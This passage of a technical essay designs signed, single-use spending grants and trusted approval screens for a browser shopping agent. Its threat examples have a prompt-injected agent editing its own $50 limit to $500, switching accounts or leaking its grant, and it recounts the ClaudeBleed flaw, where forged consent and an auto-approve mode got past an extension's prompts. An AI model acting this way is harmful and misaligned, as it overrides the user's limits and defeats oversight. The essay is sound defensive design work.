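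Step 6 refuses unknown fields because an unknown field may be a restriction. Suppose a later version of the grant adds an `item` field that names the cartridge. An older enforcement point that ignored the field would let the agent buy any ink. A missing field is just as dangerous if the software treats an absent limit as no limit. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026), a proposed identity protocol for agents, lets software ignore unknown fields in the documents that describe an agent, so that the format can be extended, but requires it to reject a token containing rules too complex for it to evaluate.

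### Changing 50 to 500

Suppose a planted review causes the model to try to raise its own $50 limit, and the agent's software has a copy of the grant. The model changes "50.00" to "500.00" and submits the result. The bytes no longer match the signature, so step 4 returns false and the enforcement point discards the record before reading the limit. Deleting the limit fails in the same way. The model could also generate its own key pair and give the altered record a valid signature, but that record would fail too, because the enforcement point checks signatures only against the issuer's public key.

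Prakash tested six kinds of attack on AIP, including an altered character, a signature from the wrong key and an expired token. AIP rejected all 600 attempts. An ordinary signed JWT stopped four of the six kinds, missing only an agent that delegated too many times and one that gave no reason for delegating. Each attack ran 100 times against software that gives the same answer every time, so the 600 rejections are closer to six results than to 600. They confirm that the signature check works as designed but are little evidence about attacks Prakash did not test.

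Firma's system stores a readable copy of each token's fields beside the signed token, and will not start if anyone has edited the copy. Ana's software should be equally strict when it shows her an active grant, taking the figures from the verified record and not from a summary that the model can change.

A signature can't correct a bad approval. If Ana approves a $500 limit in a hurry, the issuer will still sign it. A signature also adds little if one program issues and enforces the grant and keeps the record in memory that nothing else can write to. It becomes necessary when the record passes through files or software that the model can influence, or when separate programs issue and check the grant.

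### A shared key or a key pair

The issuer could protect the record with a shared key *k* instead of a key pair. It would use HMAC, a standard way to combine a key with a message, to compute a code, HMAC(*k*, *B*), that nobody can produce without *k*. The enforcement point would compute the same code and compare the two. But Prakash describes this arrangement as making "every verifier a potential forger", because the enforcement point needs *k* to check a grant, and anyone with *k* can also write one.

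With a key pair, the enforcement point holds only the public key, which can verify signatures but can't make them. For a single browser the gain is modest, because an attacker who controls the enforcement point can let every action through anyway. The gain is much larger if the shop also checks the grant, because with a shared key shop.example could write itself a $500 approval in Ana's name, and nobody could prove whether the shop or her issuer had made it.

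A leaked signing key does the same damage whether it is a shared key or the secret half of a key pair. Whoever has it can write grants with any amount, browser key and expiry time, so the 15-minute limit gives no protection. These forged grants work until every enforcement point stops trusting the key. A shared key can leak from any machine that checks grants, while the secret half of a key pair can leak only from the issuer, which has to be out of the model's reach anyway.

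Tokens are faster to verify with a shared key than with a key pair. In *CAPMAS*, a design for groups of cooperating agents, Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher (2026) measured about 0.01 milliseconds to verify a small HMAC token, which uses a shared key, and 0.20 milliseconds for one with an Ed25519 signature, which uses a key pair. But a complete request in their prototype took 10.8 seconds on average, including about 10 seconds for calls to the language model. Ana would not notice the difference on one order, so her issuer should use a key pair.

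### Passing on less authority

An agent sometimes hands part of its work to another agent. Ana's agent might ask a helper to compare cartridges, which requires reading the shop's pages but not buying anything. Narrowing lets the holder of a grant pass on less authority than it has, but never more.

Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, achieved this with a chain of HMAC codes. A macaroon is a token that starts with an identifier, to which any holder can add conditions called caveats. If Ana's grant were a macaroon, its chain might be:

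- *s*₀ = HMAC(*k*, nonce)
- *s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "total ≤ 50.00")
- *s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, "right = read")

Each code is the key for the next, and the macaroon carries only the last one. The issuer gives the agent the nonce, the spending caveat and *s*₁. The agent adds the "read" caveat, computes *s*₂ without contacting the issuer, and passes the new macaroon to the helper. To remove the "read" caveat, the helper would need *s*₁, which it can't work out from *s*₂. The helper could add "total ≤ 500.00", but all caveats must hold, so the limit would stay at $50. The issuer, which knows *k*, recomputes the chain to check that nobody has altered it. Narrowing protects Ana only from the helper, because the agent still has its own wider macaroon.

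Only a holder of *k* can check the chain, so macaroons have the weakness of any shared key. AIP's chained tokens avoid this weakness by using public-key signatures. Each agent appends a signed block of 340 to 380 bytes that narrows what the previous block allows. In Prakash's example, an orchestrating agent starts with every tool and a $5.00 budget. It gives a research agent search and browsing with a $0.50 budget, and that agent gives its helper only search with a $0.10 budget.

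Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, state a stricter rule for their system, which issues a signed token for each tool call an agent proposes. A child token *τ*′ is a valid narrowing of its parent *τ* when

*a*′ = *a*, *r*′ = *r*, *b*′ ≤ *b*, *e*′ ≤ *e* and *d*′ < *d*,

where *a* is the action, *r* the resource, *b* the number of calls, *e* the expiry time and *d* the number of further delegations allowed. The child may have fewer calls and less time, but its action and resource must be the same. A rule like this would not let Ana's agent turn its permission to buy into a permission to read. The helper would need a separate token from the issuer.

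Narrowing can fail when a child token leaves out a limit. If the parent's limit is $50 and the child has none, an enforcement point that reads only the child applies no limit. Coetzee requires the enforcement point to check the whole chain and apply every limit in it. Veski and colleagues require each agent to restate what it permits, and they allow only what every agent in the chain has permitted. An omission therefore causes a refusal rather than excess permission. Neither rule divides a budget between agents, so two helpers that each receive $50 could spend $100 in total unless something outside the tokens tracks their combined spending.

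Ana's grant is a flat signed record, so its holder can't narrow its permissions without asking the issuer for a new one. A flat record is enough for one agent placing one order, and it has fewer rules to get wrong.

### Signed facts and live state

The contents of a grant can't change after it is signed without invalidating the signature. The field `uses: 1` will still be 1 after the agent has placed the order, so the enforcement point has to record separately that it has accepted the grant. Every design has to divide its checks between the signed token and state that can change after the token is issued.

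| Design | Fixed in the token | Left to live state |
|---|---|---|
| AgentCap | Agent, session, action, resource, stated purpose, number of calls, expiry | Calls remaining, cancelled tokens |
| SPT-Txn | Overall limits, recipient, digest of one exact action, holder's key, expiry | Used tokens, cancelled tokens, trusted issuers |
| AIP | Agents in the chain, tools, budget ceiling, number of delegations, expiry | Total spending, repeated use within the token's lifetime |
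| CAPMAS | Request number, text of the request, agents in the chain, permitted operations, expiry | Cancelled requests, the secret needed to verify any token |

None of these would fit Ana's order unchanged. AgentCap's budget counts calls, and its token has no field for an amount of money or a payee. The sample policy for a bank transfer allows one call within 30 seconds. Before issuing the token, AgentCap checks that the payee's details came from a trusted source. The gateway later checks the action and the resource but not the payee, so the payee could change if the software between the two checks alters the call. Ana's signed grant includes a spending limit, which the enforcement point can compare with the order just before the order is placed.

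AIP's tokens carry a monetary budget, but the protocol does not add up what an agent spends, and its first version has no working way to cancel a token early. Prakash instead relies on token lifetimes of under an hour. An agent could still place the same $48 order several times in that period, so AIP would need a separate store of used nonces to enforce Ana's single purchase.

CAPMAS sends every request to a central service, which holds the secret for the macaroon chain. The service can cancel a request immediately, but if it fails, all the agents stop. CAPMAS also puts the user's request in the token as plain text, which every agent that handles the token can read. Ana's grant stores only a digest of the approved text, so the record doesn't reveal her wording.

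The SPT-Txn draft comes closest to covering both her limits and the order itself. Its root token sets the maximum authority. Optional tokens below it narrow that authority for other agents, and each contains a digest of its parent's exact bytes, so nobody can attach it to a different parent. A final token covers one transaction and is valid for only seconds. Coetzee reports a public reference implementation, but the July 2026 revision of the draft corrects two substantive errors in the previous revision, so the details are best treated as unsettled.

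### One exact action or a bounded class

Ana's grant covers a class of actions, namely any single purchase up to $50 on the listed sites. The alternative is to authorize one exact action. In Coetzee's draft, an exact action is an object with three parts: the tool, its parameters and the target. Ana's order might be:

```json
{
  "tool": "place_order",
  "params": {"item": "ink-black-12", "quantity": 1, "total": "48.00", "deliver_to": "home"},
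  "target": "shop.example"
}
```

The issuer signs a digest of this object. When the agent places the order, the enforcement point builds the same object from the actual request, computes its digest and compares the two. Because the two sides build the object separately, this step requires a canonical form. Coetzee warns that any divergence between their versions is "a full authorization bypass". Most divergences would probably block genuine orders, because the digests would differ. The danger is that the enforcement point could reduce two different orders to the same bytes, so that approval for one also fits the other. The draft requires amounts of money to be strings because software may round decimal numbers.

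An exact grant is safer because it would refuse the rival $44 cartridge that fits within Ana's $50 limit, since the item and the total differ from those she approved. In Suresh and Gao's tests with GPT-4o on the AgentDojo benchmark, AgentCap cut the share of successful attacks from 45.63% to 5.09%. Some of the remaining attacks worked by changing details that the policy had not restricted. Others were meant only to make the model write something, which a check on tool calls can't stop.

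Exact grants are safer, but they interrupt the user more often. Ana can approve a bounded grant at the start and then do something else, but she can't approve an exact grant until the basket is full and the delivery charge is known. If the shop then raises the price by 50 cents, the exact grant no longer covers the purchase and she has to approve another. AgentCap can issue a new token for every call because its policy engine decides automatically, in a median of about 67 microseconds. When a person has to decide, each extra request takes attention, and someone who sees too many may stop reading them.

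Tight limits can also make tasks fail. Suresh and Gao compared their system, AgentCap, with Progent, in which the model writes a policy for each task and often restricts details to the values it expects. AgentCap accepts any value that trusted information supports. With GPT-4o and no attack, agents completed 68.04% of tasks under Progent and 78.35% under AgentCap. Under attack, they completed 59.64% under Progent and 74.88% under AgentCap. Suresh and Gao ran each condition only once and were testing their own system. Progent's losses also partly reflect the model's wrong guesses about what a task would need, and Ana should guess wrong less often because she knows which cartridge her printer takes.

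Veski and colleagues measured a similar trade-off in how many permissions an agent receives. Their system matches a written request against 1,217 possible permissions and grants the most relevant ones, up to a fixed maximum. No request in the test needed more than three. With a maximum of three, the system granted every needed permission for only 67.7% of requests, and 40.2% of the permissions it granted were unnecessary. Raising the maximum to ten fully covered 90.9% of requests, but 75.6% of the permissions granted were then unnecessary. At a maximum of 60, the figures were 96.9% and 95.4%. The requests were synthetic, and no person reviewed the result. Ana's agent could ask her for a missing permission, so too tight a limit would more often interrupt her than make the task fail.

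She can make each detail exact or bounded. The account, the delivery address and the number of orders should be exact, because she knows them in advance and the shop has no good reason to change them. The total should have a ceiling, because prices and delivery charges can change. For a reorder, the item should be exact too, which means adding `item` to the record and updating the enforcement point to require it. If she wanted the agent to choose a printer, she could leave the item open at the start and approve the exact basket at checkout, though this would interrupt her one more time.

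A chain like SPT-Txn's could combine the two without a second approval. Ana approves the bounded grant, and at checkout the issuer creates an exact token for the basket if it is within her limits. This would stop a page from swapping the basket between the check and the payment. It would not prevent the purchase of the rival cartridge, because a deceived model would request an exact token for that cartridge.

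## Issuing the grant from an interface the model cannot operate

The signature protects Ana only if the model can't use the issuer's key to sign its own grants. The model may still request a grant, because it can identify what the errand requires and a request alone gives it no permission.

### Keeping the key and the button out of reach

The issuer should offer the agent only one operation, requesting a grant, and should sign only when Ana's approval arrives by another route. Hiding the signing key from the model is not enough. Even if the key is in a secure chip, the model can get any record signed if the agent has a tool that signs whatever the model supplies.

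*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) proposes a similar separation, keeping keys and tokens in a module outside the text the model works from. The module includes a wallet that runs as a separate process and accepts only messages of fixed types. It gives the same refusal whatever the reason, so that a hijacked agent can't learn the wallet's rules by probing. The paper describes the design but doesn't report a test of it. Identical refusals suit the issuer, which doesn't need to explain why it won't sign. The enforcement point should still give reasons for its refusals, because they help the agent comply.

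The approval must also come from Ana and not from other software in her browser. Page scripts and other extensions can generate clicks and messages, and the agent can click too. An agent that acts only inside web pages can't reach a dialog that the browser itself draws. But an agent that moves the computer's pointer can press any on-screen button Ana can, so approval then needs something the laptop can't simulate, such as a touch on a hardware key or a tap on her phone.

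### Permission from a person's own act

Capability systems addressed a similar problem long before AI agents. A program starts with no access to a person's files. When it needs a file, it asks the system for a file chooser, which runs as a separate trusted program called a powerbox. The requesting program cannot see or click anything in the chooser. The person picks a file, and the powerbox gives the program a capability for only that file. Picking the file both identifies it and authorizes its use, so the person doesn't have to answer a prompt such as "Allow this program to read your documents?"

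Roesner and colleagues developed the idea in 2012 as user-driven access control. An app that needs to take a photograph includes a camera button in its window, but the operating system owns the button. When a person presses it, the app gets access to the camera for that purpose, and the app can't press the button itself.

Three parts of this carry over to Ana's agent. It starts with no authority to buy, it gains authority when she uses a control it can't operate, and that authority covers only what the control specified. However, someone opening a file has to choose it anyway, so granting permission takes no extra effort. Ana delegated the errand to avoid clicking through it, so her approval is an extra step. It also comes before the action, and the model has filled in the details. Michael and Roesner's survey *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) adds that agents are harder to govern than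 ordinary programs because their behaviour varies between runs and their range of actions is open-ended.

The trusted interface can recover some of the older benefit by having Ana choose rather than just agree. It could list both of her accounts with neither selected. If a planted review had led the model to propose the office account, she would not see that proposal and would still pick her personal one. For a large purchase, the agent could fill the basket and stop, and Ana could release the order from the trusted interface after seeing the final total. This comes closest to the camera button, but it requires her to return at checkout.

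### Ana's approval screen

Here is a full version of the screen for the grant in the previous section:

```text
ALLOW ONE PURCHASE?

You asked for:  "Reorder my printer ink from shop.example"
Account:        Ana, PERSONAL (not your office account)
Spend at most:  $50.00 in total, including delivery
Orders:         1
Sites:          shop.example, and pay.example for payment
Browser:        your profile on this laptop
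Ends:           14:15 today, 15 minutes from now

The agent may choose the product within these limits.
It may not change an address, start a subscription
or place a second order.

[ Refuse ]     [ Change limits ]     [ Allow one purchase ]
```

The first line quotes what Ana typed, not the model's summary of it. The rest comes from the record the issuer will sign. This grant does not name a cartridge, and the sentence about choosing the product is meant to keep Ana from assuming that it does.

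A vague version of the same screen might look like this:

```text
Your shopping assistant needs permission to finish your order.

Account: Ana

[ Not now ]     [ Continue ]
```

The second screen omits the amount, and "Ana" could mean either of her accounts, though nothing on the screen is false. If a planted review had changed the proposal to $500 from the office account, the vague screen would look the same, while the full one would show the new amount and account.

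Designers can turn that comparison into a test. Let *D*(*g*) be the text displayed for a grant *g*. If two grants *g*₁ and *g*₂ permit different things, *D*(*g*₁) and *D*(*g*₂) should differ. A program can check this by altering one field at a time and comparing the displayed text, but it can't check whether Ana will notice the difference.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the content of a screen matters. Eighty unpaid volunteers each used one of four screens to judge 12 requests from a simulated agent, six of which were unsafe.

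| Approval screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with their combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The further gain from stating the consequence is uncertain. The adjusted estimate was 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals, with an interval from 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more. Half of the requests were unsafe, a far higher share than Ana would meet, so participants may well have been more alert than she is. Even so, they approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests when using the best screen.

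Many of the unsafe requests looked harmless on their own. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file that it built from the raw invoices and that has an ordinary name. The tool and the recipient are permitted, and only the file's history reveals the problem.

When Ana approves her grant at the start, the agent has not yet visited the shop, so the grant's terms are all she needs to see. By checkout, a review may have persuaded the agent to switch cartridges. A screen that displays "Ink, $48.00" would hide the switch. A warning such as "Not the cartridge you bought last time" would reveal it, but has to come from Ana's order records, not from the agent. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that likewise works from recorded actions. It found 89.2% of 120 violations, so a screen that relies on it would sometimes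 omit the consequence that matters.

### Tying the signature to the screen

The grant contains a digest of the text Ana approved. That digest is a reasonable record of what she saw if the same program displays the text and signs the grant, but if Ana approves on her phone and the issuer runs on her laptop, the issuer also needs evidence of what the phone displayed.

Thallapelly (2026), in *OASNT*, an Internet-Draft, has the device that displays the text sign it as well. The signing key stays in the device's secure hardware. The draft describes approval of one exact action, and for Ana that action can be the issuing of her grant:

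1. The issuer sends the phone the proposed terms.
2. The phone turns them into text by a fixed rule and displays it.
3. Ana approves, and the phone signs a short-lived token with two digests, one of the action and one of the displayed text.
4. The issuer rebuilds both strings from its own copy of the terms and computes their digests. It takes nothing from the token except values to compare.
5. If everything matches, the issuer signs the grant.

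In the draft's format, Ana's phone would display something like this:

```text
grant.issue
account: shop.example/personal
browser: ana-laptop
effect: purchase
expires: 2026-10-07T14:15:00Z
max_total: USD 50.00
sites: https://shop.example, https://pay.example
uses: 1
```

The draft recommends that the token last at most two minutes. This limit doesn't shorten Ana's errand, because the issuer uses the token immediately and the grant has its own expiry time.

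The second digest catches a mismatch that the first would miss. In one of the draft's test cases, the signed action matches the 100.00 transfer about to take place, but the signed text describes something else. A verifier that compared only the actions would allow the transfer, but the draft requires the verifier to refuse it.

According to Thallapelly, the digest identifies the text that the device's software produced, but it can't establish that anyone read the text, that it was legible, or that the operating system displayed it accurately. The digest also doesn't keep the facts current. If Ana approves a basket at $48 and the shop then raises the price, the digests still match, so the enforcement point has to read the live total.

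The fixed format also limits how helpful the screen can be. It allows no free text, which keeps out reassuring claims but also useful notes such as "not your office account". The draft's example identifies the payee as `acct_9`, which is exact but would mean nothing to most people. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people who saw little besides the exact details of the action still approved 43.3% of unsafe requests. A better format would insert the values into fixed sentences, so that software could reproduce the text exactly and Ana could understand it.

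*Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026), another Internet-Draft, addresses a different risk: that the company running the agent changes the agent's instructions after the user has agreed. The receipt lists permitted operations, prohibitions and a time window, and includes the company's instructions and a hash (digest) of them. The user signs the receipt with her own key, through the web's standard interface for passkeys and hardware keys. The signed receipt goes to a public log that nobody can rewrite unnoticed, and the agent may not start until the log confirms it. Before each action, software hashes the current instructions and stops if the hash no longer matches the one in the receipt.

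Only Ana's key can sign such a receipt, so an attacker can't forge one by taking over a separate issuer. The draft requires her to review the terms, but the receipt has no field for the text her screen displayed, so it leaves no evidence of how her device presented them. Thallapelly's second digest provides that evidence. Ana would also have to review the company's full instructions to its agent, which could run to many pages. A $48 order doesn't carry enough risk to justify the public log.

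### Places to approve

Possible places for the approval differ in what an attacker would have to control to get a false grant signed.

| Place | What the attacker must control | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Panel drawn by the agent's own extension | Any script or extension whose messages the panel trusts | A command may pass for Ana's approval |
| Dialog drawn by the browser | The browser, the operating system or the pointer | Some agents control the pointer |
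| Passkey or hardware key, with the terms on the laptop | The laptop's display, plus a touch or fingerprint from Ana | The laptop can display $50 and submit $500 for signature |
| Separate phone that displays and signs the terms | The phone, or Ana's attention | She may approve true but harmful terms |

A web page can imitate any of these screens. If the issuer accepts approval only from the genuine control, pressing a fake button produces no grant. But Ana could still get used to pressing such buttons without thinking, or enter her password on a fake screen.

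A hardware key is strong evidence that a person was present, but most such keys have no screen, so it is weak evidence of what she agreed to. Thallapelly's draft ranks approvals accordingly. The lowest level, `software`, makes no claim about hardware. The next, `platform-key`, means the device's maker vouches for a key held in hardware. The highest, `attested-display`, means the maker also vouches for the path by which the text reached the screen. The device claims a level, and a separate service records the highest level its hardware can support. The verifier uses the lower of the two, so a hijacked phone gains nothing by overstating its level.

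A second device also needs a secure connection to the issuer. Weizman reports in *ThisBash Escape* that one service for directing a desktop agent from a phone or browser let an extension on one computer reach an agent on another.

Some companies already sell parts of this arrangement. According to Biometric Update's *Hypr and Proof bring human authorization controls to AI agent workflows*, Hypr's product sends sensitive requests to a supervisor who approves them with a passkey. Proof's x401 system uses a hardware-protected key to sign evidence of the approved terms, which the receiving website can check. These are the companies' own descriptions. In Proof's system the agent presents the action for review, so approval is a weaker safeguard if people read the agent's wording instead of the exact terms the key will sign.

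A browser-owned dialog with a passkey is probably enough for Ana's ink order, provided the agent can act only inside web pages. A false approval would require control of her browser or laptop, and someone with that control could order from the shop without using the agent. Using the phone is worth the extra effort if the purchase is several thousand dollars or the agent controls the pointer.

### The ClaudeBleed disclosure

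In May 2026, the security firm LayerX disclosed a flaw in Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome, which it named ClaudeBleed. The extension accepted commands from any script running on claude.ai, Anthropic's own site, without checking who had put the script there. Another extension could supply such a script even if it had no special permissions. In LayerX's demonstrations, the agent shared a private file with an outsider and sent email in the user's name.

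The extension asked for confirmation before sensitive actions, but LayerX reported being able to forge the user's consent because the extension did not firmly tie an approval to a particular action. LayerX's recommended remedies include approvals that, like a single-use grant, cover one specific action, work once and can't be replayed.

LayerX reported the flaw on 27 April. Anthropic replied the next day that it already knew of the issue from an earlier report and that "a fix that removes the affected message handler has been merged". The new version came out on 6 May. According to LayerX, it added approval prompts but left the handler in place, and the researchers bypassed the prompts by switching the extension to its mode for acting without asking. SecurityWeek's *Vulnerability in Claude Extension for Chrome Exposes AI Agent to Takeover* gives the same account but relies on LayerX's report,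 so it is not independent confirmation.

A related weakness is better confirmed. The Hacker News (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had since limited outside scripts to nine fixed tasks, but that the extension still accepted a script's click as the user's own. Another firm, Manifold Security, had found this, and the outlet's reporters confirmed it by inspecting the extension's code. A task started this way still stopped at an approval box in the default mode, but ran in the mode for acting without asking. Anthropic had closed Manifold's report because it was already tracking the underlying problem under the ClaudeBleed report, which it said "remains open pending a complete fix". No patch had appeared by 14 July. The extension left beta on 27 August, according to GadgetBond's *Claude in Chrome is out of beta* (2026), so people may now be using a later version than those the researchers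 examined.

### What a separate issuer restores

Browsers normally stop one site from reading another's data and restrict what each extension can do. An agent that reads any tab and clicks in any signed-in service removes much of that isolation by design. *Open Sesame!*, from the newsletter aicentral, argues that approval prompts can't restore that isolation once the agent works inside the trusted area. It cites LayerX's bypass of the May patch within three hours as evidence.

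The argument is sound for prompts that belong to the agent's own extension. Whoever can command the extension may also be able to answer its prompts or turn them off. A separate issuer changes this, and Ana's order illustrates how far. Suppose a hostile extension with no permissions of its own can send her agent any command:

- It orders something before Ana has approved a grant. The enforcement point blocks the order.
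- It switches the agent to a mode for acting without asking. The order still fails, because the enforcement point requires a grant whatever mode the agent is in.
- It sends a message claiming that Ana has agreed. The issuer ignores the message, because approval can come only from the trusted interface.
- It has the agent request a $500 grant. The trusted interface displays $500, and the outcome depends on Ana.
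- It waits for her to approve the $50 grant and has the agent buy something else with it. The order goes through if it fits the limits.
- It has the agent read her order history at shop.example, which the grant allows, and report back. The issuer does nothing to prevent this.

A separate issuer therefore restores limits on what the agent can change, but does much less to limit what it can read. It also depends on the enforcement point being outside the agent's extension. If the agent and the enforcement point share an extension, an attacker who takes it over can remove the check, and aicentral's objection applies in full.

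Grants also restrict only the agent. If Ana has given another extension full access to shop.example, that extension can place an order with her cookie without using the agent. ClaudeBleed was serious because it let an extension without such access use the agent's power over signed-in accounts. A working boundary would limit such an extension to the actions allowed by whatever grant was open at the time.

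### Approval fatigue

All of this depends on Ana reading the screen, and people often stop reading. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93%. A high rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the commands are presumably safe. But the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval.

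Anthropic also tested this more directly. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at stake, and Anthropic used the results to promote an automated alternative. Ana might do better because she would be spending her own money and answering one question about a shopping errand. The decline over a session is still a good reason to ask her rarely.

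Poor prompts make the problem worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that 80 involved users who had turned on automatic approval, while 31 involved prompts that gave too little information to judge. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on interviews with software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. Software that stops asking after a run of approvals may therefore be relying on approvals that users gave without thinking.

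One remedy is to have the user approve a whole errand instead of each click. Ana's order might take a dozen turns, but she grants permission for all of them on one screen. Subramanian and Sengupta's holiday example uses two screens. The traveller first lets several agents hold flights and hotel rooms without paying, then sees the whole plan and authorizes the spending. By the second request, the traveller knows the prices and can still refuse without losing much money.

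Broader permissions also reduce the number of prompts, but they may not protect people better. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Some participants were asked to approve or block each action. Others first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something. The standing rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the share of overreaching actions that participants blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower.

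Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most rules left the decision until the agent asked. People approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead under the standing rules, and the other 15 ran automatically. Yan compared whole designs, so the experiment can't isolate what made people more permissive. Ana's grant, by contrast, fixes an amount, an account and an end time for one errand. A standing permission to spend up to $50 at any shop would save her more prompts, but any planted review could then trick the agent into spending that money.

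A third option is to handle each action according to its risk. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which software always blocks some actions, allows low-risk ones without asking, and sends the rest to a person. The actions are sorted by how much damage they could do and whether it can be undone. Within Ana's grant, the agent could read product pages and fill the basket freely. An order would need her approval, and a second review at checkout if the shop doesn't accept returns. The agent could never change her password or delivery address, so she would never see a request to approve either change.

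Automated review can replace many of the remaining prompts. In Anthropic's test, a model that checks each command blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. Anthropic announced on 22 October that similar checks would become the default in most Claude apps on several of its plans. But in Anthropic's earlier evaluation, the reviewing model missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. A grant avoids this mistake because the enforcement point reads Ana's consent from a signed record instead of inferring it from a conversation. An automated reviewer could still help her by rejecting suspicious requests before they reach her screen, as long as it cannot approve any.

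The issuer should also limit how often the agent can ask. Suppose Ana spots each bad request with 90% probability, independently of the others. An attacker who can make the agent ask *n* times then succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 10% for one request and about 65% for ten. In practice, refusing one request might make her more careful with the next, or repeated requests might tire her. After Ana refuses once, the issuer could decline further requests until she starts a new errand herself.

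## Tying the grant to one account and one browser

Ana has two accounts at shop.example. Both have the same web address, so a list of allowed sites can't restrict the agent to one of them. Suppose she used the office account last, so the shop opens in it. The agent puts the $42 cartridge in the basket and clicks "Place order". The site, the $48 total, the time and the number of orders all match the grant, but the shop bills her employer and sends the parcel to the office. This can happen without an attacker, but a planted review could also cause it by claiming that the shop now sells printer supplies only to business accounts.

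The Internet-Draft *A Verifier-Side Acceptance Profile for Channel-Bound Agent Identity and Authorization* (Okutomi, 2026) calls this "context diversion", when software accepts genuine credentials in the wrong setting, such as for another organisation or another task. The signature on Ana's grant is valid and her session is real, so checking them doesn't reveal the mistake. The enforcement point has to check independently which account the order will come from.

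### Identifying the account

Checking the name at the top of the page is simplest but unreliable, because both accounts may display "Hello, Ana". An email address is more specific, but Ana can change it, and a shop may let a personal and a business account share one. Both checks also rely on page text, some of which comes from strangers. A review can contain the words "Signed in as ana@home.example", and another extension may be able to rewrite the page header. The text can also be out of date. If Ana switches accounts in one tab, a tab she opened earlier may still show the old name while the browser sends the new account's cookie.

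A stable account identifier is better evidence. The shop assigns this string, such as `cust_48213`, when someone opens an account, and never changes or reuses it. The enforcement point requests the identifier directly from the shop, using the same cookie that the order will use, and compares it with the one in the grant. The shop has to provide a URL that returns the identifier. Its own pages may already use one, but if the URL is undocumented, the shop can change it without notice. The enforcement point should refuse the order if it doesn't get a usable identifier.

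The word "personal" in Ana's grant is only her own label, so the issuer should add the shop's identifier:

```json
"account": {"site": "https://shop.example", "id": "cust_48213", "label": "personal"}
```

Ana links each label to its account identifier once, by signing in to the account herself while the trusted interface records the link. The model must not supply this link. If it could attach the label "personal" to the office account, the approval screen would name the wrong account and every later check would still pass.

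Ana can use a separate browser profile for each account without any help from the shop. Browsers keep each profile's cookies apart, so if she runs the agent in a profile where only her personal account is signed in, it has no office session to switch to. The agent could still sign in to the office account with a saved password, but a password manager can guard against that. According to 1Password, as reported in Biometric Update's *Delegated identity stack emerges for AI agents to authenticate, act and pay*, its integration with Claude shows the user which credential the agent is requesting and why. After the user approves with a biometric check, 1Password fills in the credential without showing it to the model. If the agent tried to use the office account, Ana would see a request for the office password.

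The third method is a delegated session, which the shop creates for the agent and keeps separate from Ana's own. The shop's records tie the delegated session to one account, so the agent can't switch accounts, whatever the page displays. The shop can also give the agent fewer rights than Ana has.

| Method | What the shop must provide | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stable account identifier | An address that returns the identifier of the signed-in account | The account changes after the check |
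| Separate browser profile | Nothing | The agent or Ana signs in to the office account there |
| Delegated session | A session for the agent, with limits that the shop enforces | The agent approves its own session, or the limits are too loose |

The agent could approve its own session if the shop's consent page opens in the browser it controls. Ana is already signed in there, so the shop may not ask for her password again. She should give that consent on her phone or in a window the agent can't reach, as she does when she approves a grant.

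A separate browser profile is the most practical choice for the ink order because she can set it up today. An identifier check is also worth adding if the shop supports it, because it catches sign-ins to the wrong account.

### An account switch after the check

Suppose the enforcement point requests the current account from the shop and receives `cust_48213`. Before the enforcement point releases the order, Ana switches to the office account in another tab to look up an invoice. The check was correct when it ran, but the order goes to the office.

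If the shop uses a different cookie for each account, the enforcement point can confirm that the order carries the same cookie as the identity request did. Some shops may instead use one cookie for both accounts and record the current account on their own servers, so the cookie stays the same after a switch. In that case, the enforcement point could wait for other requests to the shop to finish, hold back new ones, check the account and then send the order. This works only if it controls every route from the browser to the shop.

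The shop can close the gap more reliably by accepting the expected account identifier with the order and refusing the order if the account differs, so that it checks the account and places the order in one step. Reading the account from the confirmation page also catches the error, but only after the shop has taken the order, when Ana can only cancel it.

### A key that stays in the browser

The account check doesn't establish where a grant is being used. A grant that software accepts from anyone is a bearer token, which is risky for an agent to hold. Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) point out in *CapSeal* that a model can leak a credential it holds through tool inputs, logs or a paraphrase. A planted review might lead Ana's agent to paste its grant into a contact form, and the copy would still pass the signature check.

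Proof of possession makes the copy useless by requiring a private key that isn't part of it. The `browser_key` field in Ana's grant is there for this purpose. Let *H* be the SHA-256 digest, *B* the bytes of the grant and *R* the order request:

1. The browser creates a private key *q* and a public key *Q* for Ana's profile. It stores *q* where software can use it but not copy it, such as in the laptop's security chip.
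2. The issuer receives *Q* from the browser, not from the model, and puts the fingerprint *H*(*Q*) in the grant before signing.
3. When the agent tries to place the order, the enforcement point generates a challenge *c*, a random value it has not used before.
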